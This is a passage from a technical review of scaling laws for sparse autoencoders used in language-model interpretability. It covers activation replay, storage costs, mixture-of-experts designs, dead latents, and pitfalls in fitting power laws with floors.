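N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

effective activations. When R is much smaller than R*, replayed activations are almost as good as fresh ones. When R is much larger, N_eff levels off at (1 + R*) times the buffer size. The fitted R* shrinks with the dictionary width D:

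R* = 103.3 × D^(−0.526)

Explained variance is then

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

The first subtracted term is the loss from having too few latents, and the second is the loss from having too little effective data. Koriagin and colleagues do not state the units of D and N_eff, so the units here are inferred. The constants match their tables only if D is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of activations. With these units, the law gives an EV of 0.580 for the 16k dictionary trained on 1 million activations replayed 128 times, the same as the measured value. If D and N_eff counted single latents and activations, the law would give the narrowest dictionary an EV of about 0.757 at the largest budget, compared with the measured 0.653.

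With these units, R* is about 24 for 16k latents and 8 for 128k, so wider dictionaries benefit less from replay. A buffer of 20 million activations replayed for 64 passes counts as about 466 million effective activations for the 16k dictionary and 181 million for the 128k one.

The typical fitting error is 0.0048 in EV. A simpler version with the same R* for every width fits worse, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. Koriagin and colleagues also tested predictions on data that they had left out of the fit:

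- Fitting only the smallest and largest budgets gave predictions for the 640-million budget with a typical error of 0.0031, and the predicted saturation points were within one grid step of the measured ones.
- Fitting only the three narrower widths predicted the 128k dictionary well at 1.28 billion tokens, but less accurately at the smaller budgets, where that dictionary had not finished training.
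- For other layers and models, they kept the exponents and replay constants and refitted only the levels. The errors were at most 0.0009, but all of these runs had 32k latents, so they do not test the width exponent.

The law is less reliable for choosing a buffer size than these errors suggest, because its typical error is about as large as the 0.005 tolerance that defines saturation. The fitted and measured saturation points agree in six of the twelve configurations, and in the other six the fitted point is one grid step too large. For example, with 16k latents and 1.28 billion tokens, the law puts a 20-million buffer 0.009 below fresh data and a 40-million buffer 0.004 below, so the fitted saturation point is 40 million, while the measured one is 20 million.

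The ceiling of 0.760 corresponds to a floor of 0.24 in normalized MSE, compared with 0.199 in the GPT-4 law at the same k. The width exponents differ much more, at 0.486 for Llama and 0.163 for GPT-4. Yet between 16k and 128k latents, total error falls at almost the same rate, with a log-log slope of about 0.10 for Llama and 0.09 for GPT-4. Most of the difference in exponents therefore comes from the fitted floors, which are only weakly constrained by four widths spanning a factor of eight.

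### How far the replay result extends

Koriagin and colleagues also found the flattening outside the main grid, in SAEs with 32k latents trained on layers 5, 15 and 25 of Llama-3.1 8B and on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The best EV was 0.796 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.743 for the 8-billion-parameter one, which fits OpenAI's finding that larger subject models are harder to reconstruct at fixed width and sparsity. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all saturated at 40 million activations.

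The type of text had some effect. With 640 million training tokens and 32k latents, Python code saturated at 40 million activations and mathematical text at 80 million. Halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the required buffer at three of the four widths.

Each point on the main grid comes from a single training run, without error bars, and the full grid covers one layer of one model at one sparsity. SAEBench scores did not drop sharply at the recommended buffer sizes, but Koriagin and colleagues ran the benchmark for only one budget and three widths.

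Low reconstruction error also does not mean that a small dataset gives the same latents as a large one. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and two other models. They used either 500 million activations or a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each freshly generated batch, which gave 5 million, 25 million or 50 million activations in total. With 25 million or 50 million, the fraction of loss recovered was generally very close to the full-data result, and even 5 million left only a modest gap.

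They then paired each latent with its best one-to-one counterpart in the SAE trained on 500 million activations, comparing both encoder and decoder directions. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match at 5 million activations, and 29% did at 50 million. Most latents still had no strict match at 50 million, even though reconstruction had almost stopped improving by then.

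Some of this mismatch may come from random initialization, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents from reduced and full data converge as the data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same directions. If several different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, more data may not make two runs agree. The choice between fresh and replayed data therefore depends on the purpose. A plateau in EV is a reasonable stopping point for measuring reconstruction error, but a poor one for claiming that a particular latent exists.

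### What activations cost to generate and store

A residual stream activation in Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and takes 8 KiB at 16-bit precision, so storing 1.28 billion of them takes 9.54 TiB. The buffers Koriagin and colleagues recommend take 153 GiB for the 16k dictionary, 64 times less, and 1.19 TiB for the 128k dictionary, 8 times less.

Replay also saves subject-model compute, since the model has to produce each stored activation only once. If C_gen is the cost of generating one activation and C_SAE the cost of one SAE update on it, then fresh data costs

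N (C_gen + C_SAE) / (U × C_gen + N × C_SAE)

times as much as replaying a buffer of U activations for N training tokens. A rough count shows when this matters. At two operations per parameter, running the first half of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion operations per token. By the formula for SAE cost, an update takes about 0.8 billion operations for 16k latents and 6.4 billion for 128k. With the recommended buffers, replay would cut the total compute by a factor of about 9.5 for the narrow dictionary and 1.9 for the wide one. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure actual running times.

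*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind suite of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. The suite used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB of activations to disk. For a single location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations at 32-bit precision take about 100 TiB. They wanted to train several SAEs on the same activations with different sparsity settings, so without storage they would have had to generate the activations repeatedly. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them one more time.

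Reading the data fast enough was also a problem. An SAE has so few layers that each update is quick, so training one on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. The team built shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same reads. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations, or about 24 hours for 8 billion tokens.

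Gemma Scope trained its SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million latents on 16 billion, and the others on 8 billion. Training data therefore grew fourfold while width grew 64-fold. Under OpenAI's n^0.65 rule, the data would have had to grow about 15-fold to keep every width equally close to convergence. Unless the narrow SAEs had far more data than they needed, the wide ones stopped early, and a comparison between widths would understate how much extra latents help.

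If the replay result carried over to Gemma 2 9B, a buffer of 160 million activations for a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents would take about 2 TiB instead of 100 TiB. But 8 billion training tokens are more than six times the largest budget that Koriagin and colleagues tested, and they tested only one sparsity.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters.

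The second suite also includes SAE-like models that read from or write to several layers at once. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the parameter count of these models grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's latents need decoders for other layers. The number of operations grows the same way in a naive implementation, but sparse kernels like OpenAI's reduced that growth to roughly linear. The team spread the parameters over many devices and shortened training by starting these models from SAEs already trained on single layers.

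### Cutting the cost with mixtures of experts

Replay reduces the cost of data but leaves the cost of the SAE itself unchanged. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce that cost by computing only part of the dictionary for each token. In the Switch SAEs of Mudide and colleagues, a router picks one of N experts, each with n/N latents. The cost per token falls from

12nd to 6 × (dN + 2nd/N)

where dN is the size of the router. With few experts the router is negligible, and the saving is close to a factor of N.

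With many experts, the router accounts for a significant share of the operations. Mudide and colleagues report up to 128 times fewer operations with 128 experts and 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, and the SAEs still performed about as well as dense ReLU SAEs. But at these sizes the router accounts for a quarter of the remaining operations, so the formula gives about 96 times fewer.

The cost in quality depends on where in the subject model the activations come from. For a Switch SAE with eight experts and the same width as a TopK SAE, the losses in EV were small in the residual stream and larger elsewhere:

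| Activations | TopK EV | Switch EV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, feed-forward output | 0.782 | 0.733 |

Mudide and colleagues expect the largest practical gains in very large runs, where each expert can sit on its own GPU.

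*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes Scale SAE, a design that aims to reduce the duplication of directions across experts. It activates two or more experts per token and picks the strongest latents across all of them. Features from different experts can then combine on one token, so there is less need for each expert to learn its own copy. Activating e experts instead of one multiplies the encoder's compute by e, so the design loses some of the savings from using experts.

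## Dead latents as dictionaries widen

Every latent in a dictionary adds to the compute needed for training, but only latents that activate can improve the reconstruction. In some very wide dictionaries most latents are dead, so the width on a scaling plot can be several times the number of directions the SAE uses.

### How a latent dies

On each token, a TopK SAE keeps the k latents with the highest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its weights would not change the error, so its gradient is zero. If a latent is zeroed on every token, its weights stay the same until changes elsewhere in the SAE bring it into the top k.

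In the toy dictionary, the latent (0, 1) has a positive score on both activations but is never selected for the only slot, so it gets no gradient from either.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) calls this case dead-by-TopK and distinguishes it from dead-by-ReLU, in which a latent's score is negative on every token. In the paper's experiments on synthetic activations, dead-by-TopK latents revived within about 200,000 training steps, because the active latents' activations shrank and made room in the top k. Dead-by-ReLU latents revived much more slowly, and only as the SAE's learned offset b_pre shifted; they never revived when Simon and colleagues froze the offset.

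Barez and colleagues note that too strong an L1 penalty early in training can also silence latents before they become useful.

### Why width makes death likelier

At fixed k, a wider dictionary spreads the same number of activations over more latents. At k = 32, the average latent activates about 9,800 times in a 10-million-token sample if the dictionary has 32,768 latents, but only 19 times if it has 16.8 million. Firing rates vary across latents, and Gao and colleagues found that their logarithms have a roughly bell-shaped distribution whose peak moves down as width grows at fixed k. More of the lower tail then falls below the usual cutoff for dead latents, one activation in 10 million tokens.

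Width also matters before training starts. Simon and colleagues derive an approximate share of latents that are dead at random initialization:

P(dead) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and γ is the size of the mean activation divided by the size of the variation around it. C is the largest fluctuation expected over the sample, about 4.26 standard deviations for 100,000 tokens. The threshold t is how far above average a latent must score to be among the top k of n, and it grows with n. For γ = 3 and k = 64, the formula gives 84% dead at 8,192 latents and 97% at 131,072. The dead-by-ReLU share is Φ(−C/γ), about 8% in this example, and does not depend on width.

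Many of these latents revive during training, and γ is small in many language models. It is below 1 in GPT-2 but about 15 in AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein structure model. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, while 72% of latents were dead on AlphaFold 3. They trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but did not test dictionaries with millions of latents.

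### The published figures and their recipes

| Subject model | Width | Dead | Alive width | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | ReLU with L1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | ReLU with L1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | ReLU with L1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 7% | 15.6 million | TopK with two countermeasures, 40 billion tokens |
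| GPT-2 small | about 2 million | up to 90% | as low as 0.2 million | TopK, k = 32, no countermeasures |
| Small Anthropic transformers | 131,072 in the published runs | below 1% | about 0.13 million | ReLU with L1, about 820 million tokens |

In these figures, the share of dead latents does not depend on width alone. The GPT-4 dictionary is four times as wide as the middle Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but its share of dead latents is a fifth as large. It also has more alive latents than the widest Sonnet dictionary, despite being half as wide.

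The runs used different losses and different amounts of data per latent. The GPT-4 run used about 2,400 tokens per latent, and the small-transformer runs used about 6,250. Templeton and colleagues chose a compute-optimal training length for the widest Sonnet SAE, which can leave rare latents with too little data.

Width alone does not determine the share of dead latents. In April 2024, Anthropic described a training setup that left less than 1% of latents dead and seemed to need no revival method. It had also widened dictionaries to single-digit millions of latents "without issues" on its test models. Templeton and colleagues used the same setup on Claude 3 Sonnet, but 35% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 4 million. The subject model, training length and learning rate all changed between the two projects, so it is unclear which mattered most.

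Gao and colleagues compared runs at the same width on the same GPT-2 small activations. Their countermeasures removed most of the dead latents, and the runs with many dead latents had substantially worse error. In that case, the latents died because of the training method, not because the activations had no more structure to learn.

### How the countermeasures work

Gao and colleagues and Anthropic both initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which can help keep latents from dying. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines the activations it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Transposed initialization makes the two directions parallel at the start, and they can then diverge during training. Suppose instead that a latent's encoder direction is (1, 0), its decoder direction is (0, 1) and the activation is (5, 0). The latent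 adds (0, 5), which raises the squared error from 25 to 50. Training can lower the error quickly by making the latent less active, which moves it toward never activating. If the decoder direction were also (1, 0), the latent would reconstruct the activation exactly.

**The auxiliary loss.** On each token, Gao and colleagues compute the error that the SAE leaves, e = x − x̂. They take the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use only those to reconstruct e. The training loss becomes

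L + (1/32) × ‖e − ê‖²

where ê is the dead latents' reconstruction. Dead latents thus receive a gradient toward whatever the active ones miss, without having to win a slot. The method, called AuxK, adds about 10% to the compute. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from AuxK and transposed initialization together.

Simon and colleagues point out that AuxK applies ReLU before the reconstruction, so a dead latent with a negative score still gets no gradient. In their synthetic runs, AuxK mainly kept additional latents from becoming dead-by-ReLU. At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. Setting b_pre to the center of the activations before training removes the cause, because the mean no longer shifts the scores. On ESM3, a protein model, this cut the share of latents dead at initialization from 83% to near zero.

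Centering alone does not prevent dead latents when the activations vary mostly in a few directions. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and about 58% of SAE latents stayed dead after training with centering. Simon and colleagues eliminated these dead latents by rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) examines a similar problem in SAEs trained on attention outputs.

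Resampling replaces dead latents instead of giving them a gradient. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version for TopK SAEs. For each dead latent, the training code finds the activation in the current batch with the largest reconstruction error and resets the latent's direction to match that error. It skips this step when more than 80% of latents are dead. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small four times during training, and these baselines ended with few dead latents.

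In January 2025, Anthropic replaced ReLU with JumpReLU and added the pre-act loss, a small penalty on how far each inactive latent falls short of its threshold. An inactive latent therefore always gets a gradient that pushes it toward activating. The coefficient is only 3 × 10⁻⁶ because the penalty applies to nearly every latent on every token.

Anthropic also changed the initialization, setting each latent's encoder bias so that the latent activates on a fraction 10,000/n of a data sample, where n is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are therefore active per token at the start, whatever the width. In an SAE with 33.5 million latents, each starts out active on about 0.03% of tokens. The sparsity penalty then rises throughout training, whereas in the April 2024 recipe it reached full strength after 5% of the steps. Anthropic calls the pre-act loss "extremely helpful" against dead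 latents, but it did not test every change separately and gave no dead fraction for the new recipe.

### Dead fractions reported in 2025 and 2026

Even with countermeasures, the share of dead latents in more recent SAEs still ranges from zero to about 90%. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with both transposed initialization and AuxK. With 50 million tokens from layer 27, 77.4% of latents were dead at a width of about 16,000 and 89.4% at about 49,000, so tripling the width gave only about 1.4 times as many alive latents. With 500 million tokens from layer 18, none were dead at a width of 65,536. The layer and the amount of data both changed, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

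*Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, a model card on Hugging Face, lists no dead latents among 16,384 after about 50 million tokens. That SAE was trained on the feed-forward output of layer 16, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. This result from one layer is a poor guide to the share of dead latents in a suite such as *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents per SAE.

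Sparsity has a clearer effect. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini and reports that 29% of latents were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256. AuxK cut the share to 0.4% at k = 64 and 2% at k = 128. Lowering k at fixed width leaves fewer slots per latent, as does widening the dictionary at fixed k, so the rise in dead latents at small k fits the counting argument.

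According to *Aligned Training* (2026), about 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with only 4,096 latents. A training constraint brought that fraction near zero without resampling or auxiliary losses. It did the same for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

Studies define dead latents differently, which complicates these comparisons. *Explanations that Transfer* counts a latent as dead if it never activates on the training texts or queries. Barez and colleagues suggest a firing rate below 0.01% as a possible threshold, but note that it should be adapted to the case. By the 0.01% threshold, the average latent in a dictionary of 16.8 million with k = 32 would be dead, since it activates on 0.0002% of tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found that latents it had flagged as dead still activated occasionally, but far less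 often than once per counting window. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that studies comparing Gated and TopK SAEs have conflicting results on dead latents and differ in how they matched widths and which countermeasures they used. Google DeepMind plotted how often latents fire in Gemma Scope 2 but gave no dead fraction.

### What dead latents do to a scaling curve

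Suppose that an SAE's error depends only on its alive width, falls as that width to the power 0.2 and has no floor. Suppose also that a dictionary of 262,144 latents has an error of 0.40 and no dead latents. The table applies the dead shares of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs to this invented law:

| Nominal width | Alive width | Error | Error if no latents were dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 262,144 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
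| 1,048,576 | 1.03 million | 0.304 | 0.303 |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 0.187 | 0.152 |

The errors lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.2 when plotted against alive width on logarithmic axes. Against nominal width, the slope is almost −0.2 up to a million latents and about −0.14 after that, because the widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the million-latent one but only 11 times as many alive.

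A researcher with only the first three SAEs could easily mistake this bend for a floor. A power law in nominal width with a floor of 0.18 fits the three errors exactly. It predicts an error of 0.210 for the fourth SAE, but the actual error is 0.187, and a somewhat wider dictionary would bring it below 0.18.

Something similar may have happened in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which reports TopK SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, trained with AuxK. Sparser and wider SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never did. Among the sparser SAEs, extra width had no measurable effect on the error, and the paper gives the remaining dead latents as a possible reason. Without the fraction of dead latents, the flat error would look like evidence that a wider sparse dictionary could not reconstruct the activations any better.

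Reconstruction error is therefore better plotted against alive width than nominal width. Alive width also tracks which concepts get their own latent in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. Compute still depends on nominal width, because the encoder multiplies by every row, dead or not. The widest Sonnet dictionary needs almost three times as many encoder operations as its alive latents alone would.

Alive width is also an imperfect measure. Researchers choose the nominal width, but the alive width results from training and depends on how long they train and how they count live latents. AuxK acts on a latent only until it activates again, so a latent that fires about once in 10 million tokens can count as alive. A dead latent also does not always mean that the dictionary is missing a direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined a Gemma Scope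 SAE with about 262,000 latents and found a group of latents, each with a decoder direction almost identical to that of a neighbor that had not activated in more than 250 million tokens. Reviving an exact copy would raise the alive width without adding a new direction.

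## How fitting choices change the result

The exponent and the floor both depend on how researchers fit the curve, and errors generated from a known law show by how much. At k = 32, the GPT-4 law has an exponent of 0.163 and a floor of 0.199. It gives a normalized MSE of 0.4745 at 2^15 latents and 0.4189 at 2^17. Suppose a researcher has only these two errors and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no floor. The slope is

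ln(0.4745 / 0.4189) / ln(4) = 0.090

The fitted exponent is little more than half the true one. The line passes exactly through both points, so the fit shows no sign of the error.

Zaher and colleagues give a formula for the size of the mistake. If R_lo and R_hi are the reducible errors at the narrower and wider dictionary, then

slope of the line = a − ln[(1 + B/R_hi) / (1 + B/R_lo)] / ln(n_hi / n_lo)

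R_lo is 0.276 and R_hi is 0.220, so the correction is 0.073, the difference between 0.163 and 0.090. The bias grows as the floor makes up more of the error.

The bias is as large in real SAEs. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B with enough widths to fit a floor, Zaher and colleagues found exponents between 0.38 and 0.40 at k = 50. When they fit the same layers without a floor, the exponents were between 0.12 and 0.23. Leaving out the floor makes error seem to fall half as fast at one layer as at another, whereas the fits with a floor suggest that the rates are almost equal and the floors differ.

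Error falls faster with SAE width for text embeddings than for GPT-4 when both are fitted without a floor over the same widths. O'Neill and colleagues found exponents of 0.13 and 0.14 for embeddings at k = 32, using SAEs with 3,072 to 12,288 latents. Over that range, a fit without a floor to the GPT-4 law has an exponent of only 0.105. The GPT-4 law's own exponent, 0.163, is higher because that law includes a floor.

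The mistake grows when a researcher extends the line beyond the sweep:

| Width | GPT-4 law | Floorless line | Line too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^17 (131,072) | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0% |
| 2^20 (1.05 million) | 0.356 | 0.347 | 2% |
| 2^24 (16.8 million) | 0.299 | 0.271 | 9% |
| 2^30 (1.07 billion) | 0.250 | 0.186 | 25% |

The error in the required width is much larger than the error in the MSE. According to the fitted line, an SAE reaches an MSE of 0.25 with about 41 million latents, but under the true law it needs about a billion. Beyond roughly 500 million latents, the line drops below the floor.

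### Why two widths cannot fix a floor

A power law with a floor has three unknowns (A, a and B), and two widths supply only two equations. For any floor below the smaller error, some exponent fits both points exactly. All the laws in this table give 0.4745 at 2^15 latents and 0.4189 at 2^17:

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Error at 2^19 | Error at 2^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.370 | 0.271 |
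| 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.372 | 0.282 |
| 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.375 | 0.299 |
| 0.30 | 0.277 | 0.381 | 0.331 |
| 0.35 | 0.427 | 0.388 | 0.359 |

A higher floor goes with a steeper exponent, so an error in one produces an error in the other.

A third width makes the floor solvable in principle. If each width is the same multiple of the one before, the reducible error shrinks by the same factor at each step, and the three errors L1, L2 and L3 determine the floor:

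B = (L1 × L3 − L2²) / (L1 + L3 − 2 × L2)

With the errors at 2^15, 2^17 and 2^19, the formula recovers a floor of 0.199. But in the table, the law with no floor and the true law differ by only 0.005 at 2^19. If the middle value is off by 0.002 in either direction, the formula gives a floor anywhere from 0.08 to 0.26. With widths of 2^15, 2^19 and 2^23, the same error in the middle value gives a floor between 0.18 and 0.22. The range of widths therefore matters as much as their number.

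Scaling laws fitted to language models have the same problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied laws of the same form, a constant plus one or more power terms. On synthetic data with one size variable, the parameter values that fitted well formed a long, curved region, and the curves they produced spread apart as size grew. In another synthetic example, two fits were both within 1% of the best possible fitting loss, but at 300 times the largest training scale, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

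They then examined four published sets of language model runs. The standard method starts a local search from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result. Other fits matched the data at least as well, but their predictions of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard method missed the best fit, with a fitting loss 2% to 180% above the minimum. The language model laws have five parameters and the SAE width law has three, so the same factors may not apply to SAEs.

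### Sparsity that drifts between widths

The slope of loss against width is only meaningful if sparsity stays constant, and methods that use a sparsity penalty let it vary. Anthropic saw L0 change by 30% between runs with almost equal MSE. Under the GPT-4 law, a straight line between 2^15 and 2^17 latents has a slope of 0.102 if L0 is 64 at both widths. A 30% change in L0 at the wider width would make the slope 0.061 if L0 fell to 45, or 0.132 if it rose to 83.

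Comparisons between SAE designs can go wrong in the same way. In the replay study, Koriagin and colleagues trained TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 32k latents on the same data. Explained variance was 0.763 for JumpReLU and 0.681 for TopK, but the JumpReLU SAE used about 100 active latents per token instead of 32. Under the GPT-4 law, going from 32 to 100 active latents at this width lowers the error by 0.069, which is most of the 0.083 gap. Koriagin and colleagues therefore do not rank the two designs.

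Researchers can correct for drift by training several SAEs at each width and interpolating to a common L0, as Gao and colleagues did. Zaher and colleagues tested their interpolation by leaving out one SAE at a time and predicting its error from the others. The median R², the share of variation explained by the predictions, was 0.998 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.9996 for the 9B model. Interpolation is reliable only if the SAEs at each width have L0 values on both sides of the target.

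The full training loss depends on the L1 coefficient λ, so plotting it instead of the MSE does not solve the problem. In Anthropic's four-layer transformer, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the sum of latent activations from 30.4 to 12.5, but the penalty term (λ times that sum) rose from 61 to 125. A curve that included both SAEs would show a higher loss for the one with smaller activations, even if their reconstructions were equally good.

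The same λ can also push toward sparsity more strongly on one dataset than on another. If every activation doubles in size, the squared error becomes four times as large but the L1 term only doubles, so the penalty is effectively half as strong. Anthropic therefore scales each dataset so that the average length of its activation vectors is the square root of their dimension.

### Runs that have not converged

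An undertrained wide dictionary has extra error that looks like a floor. The replay study shows the effect clearly because it trained the same four widths at three token budgets. This table uses the best explained variance that Koriagin and colleagues report for each width and budget. It takes the implied floor from the 16k, 32k and 64k dictionaries with the three-width formula, and uses the resulting law to predict the error at 128k:

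| Training tokens | Slope, 16k to 32k | Slope, 64k to 128k | Implied floor | Predicted error at 128k | Measured error at 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.334 | 0.335 | 0.327 |
| 640 million | 0.122 | 0.056 | 0.259 | 0.287 | 0.289 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.121 | 0.083 | 0.216 | 0.280 | 0.280 |

The implied floor drops by a third as training gets longer, even though the subject model, layer and sparsity stay the same. At the smallest budget, the 128k dictionary has an error below the implied floor. The prediction is accurate only at 1.28 billion tokens.

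Mixing token budgets within one curve is worse. The 128k dictionary's errors at 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens differ by less than 0.01, but using the shorter run alongside a 64k dictionary trained for 1.28 billion tokens changes the slope between them from 0.083 to 0.039. With the 32k dictionary as the third point, the implied floor rises from 0.23 to 0.28.

The training data in Gemma Scope grows more slowly than the dictionary width, so the widest SAEs are probably the least converged. Zaher and colleagues removed points that no power law with a floor could produce, such as a wider dictionary with a higher error than a narrower one at the same sparsity, and kept 193 of 212. Most of the removed points came from the two widest dictionaries. Those widths also carry the most information about the floor, so removing the points leaves the floor less certain.

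A fixed learning rate can have the same effect. Koriagin and colleagues used the same peak rate for all widths from 16k to 128k, a range over which Gao and colleagues' 1/√n rule would cut the rate by a factor of 2.8. They did not measure whether this raised the error of the widest SAEs. Even a small increase would matter, because adding 3% to the error at the wider of two widths a factor of four apart lowers the slope by 0.021. For the GPT-4 law at k = 32, the slope would fall from 0.090 to 0.069.

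Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, tested how the choice of learning rate affects scaling laws for language models. They trained models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters at several learning rates, and the best rate was four times higher for the smallest models than for the largest. When they fitted scaling laws to runs that used the same rate for every model size, the results varied dramatically with the rate. The fit with the lowest loss used the rate that was best for the largest models but too low for the smallest, so a close fit is no evidence that the learning rates were right.

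### Averaging, normalization and noise

A few tokens can dominate an average error. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as the others, so its squared length is more than 100 times as large. In a 64-token context, that one token accounts for about 61% of the total squared length. It is also unusually easy to reconstruct. Suppose its relative error is 0.02 and every other token's is 0.40. Dividing the total squared error by the total squared length gives 0.17, but averaging the relative errors of all the tokens gives 0.39. Gao and colleagues avoid this by scaling every activation to the same length.

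Zaher and colleagues divide each token's error by the squared length of its activation, so a token with a very short activation can have a huge relative error. Because the plain average was unstable, they average only the middle 90% of tokens. Their main results barely changed when they used the median or an angle-based measure instead. However, trimming also removes the worst-reconstructed tokens, so the result is no longer the error over all the activations.

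The choice of denominator alone can change the error by a large factor. The toy SAE with three latents has a normalized MSE of 0.08, but measuring each error as a share of the token's own squared length gives an average of 0.01. Dividing every error by the same constant rescales A and B equally and leaves the exponent unchanged. Weighting tokens differently can also change the exponent if error falls faster on some tokens than on others. Floors from different laboratories are therefore not directly comparable.

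Random variation between training runs also affects the fit, and researchers often train only one SAE per setting. In the replay study, at the 128-million-token budget, doubling the width from 16k lowers the error by 0.022, the next doubling lowers it by 0.004, and the one after that by 0.008. No power law with a floor can produce this pattern, because each doubling would lower the error by less than the one before. The irregularity could come from chance or from uneven undertraining, and a single run per setting is not enough to tell which.

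The floor is poorly determined even at the largest token budget. At 1.28 billion tokens, the errors for 32k, 64k and 128k latents are 0.319, 0.297 and 0.280, which give a floor of about 0.23. Raising the middle error by 0.002 would move the floor to 0.01, and lowering it by 0.002 would move it to 0.26. Adding the 16k dictionary and the smaller budgets constrains the fit further, but this requires extra assumptions about how error depends on the amount of data.

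*Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) describes how to measure the uncertainty in a fitted slope by training several models with different random seeds at each size, resampling the results 1,000 times, and fitting a line to each resample. The middle 95% of the slopes is the confidence interval.

Such intervals can be much wider than researchers expect. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study of language models reported an interval about 0.001 wide for the exponent that divides compute between parameters and data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data points from a published figure and found a width of about 0.045, close to the result of an earlier re-analysis. The central estimate of about 0.5 did not change. Gao and colleagues give the coefficients of the GPT-4 law without intervals, so readers cannot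 tell how uncertain its floor is.

### What a sound fit reports

Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described how they fitted the curve, and most did not report testing the law in any meaningful way. For an SAE width law, the errors above suggest reporting at least the following:

- Three or more widths, spread as widely as compute allows, with the alive width of each dictionary. Two widths give a slope over that range but say nothing about a floor.
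- The L0 at every width. If the researcher interpolated to match sparsity, the report should include a test on SAEs left out of the interpolation.
- A convergence check at each width, especially the widest, such as the change in error when training lasts twice as long. The learning rate needs its own sweep at several widths.
- A held-out width. The researcher fits the law without the widest dictionary and then compares the prediction with the measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends looking at the residuals, the differences between the fitted and measured errors. If they follow a pattern instead of scattering randomly, the formula may be missing something.
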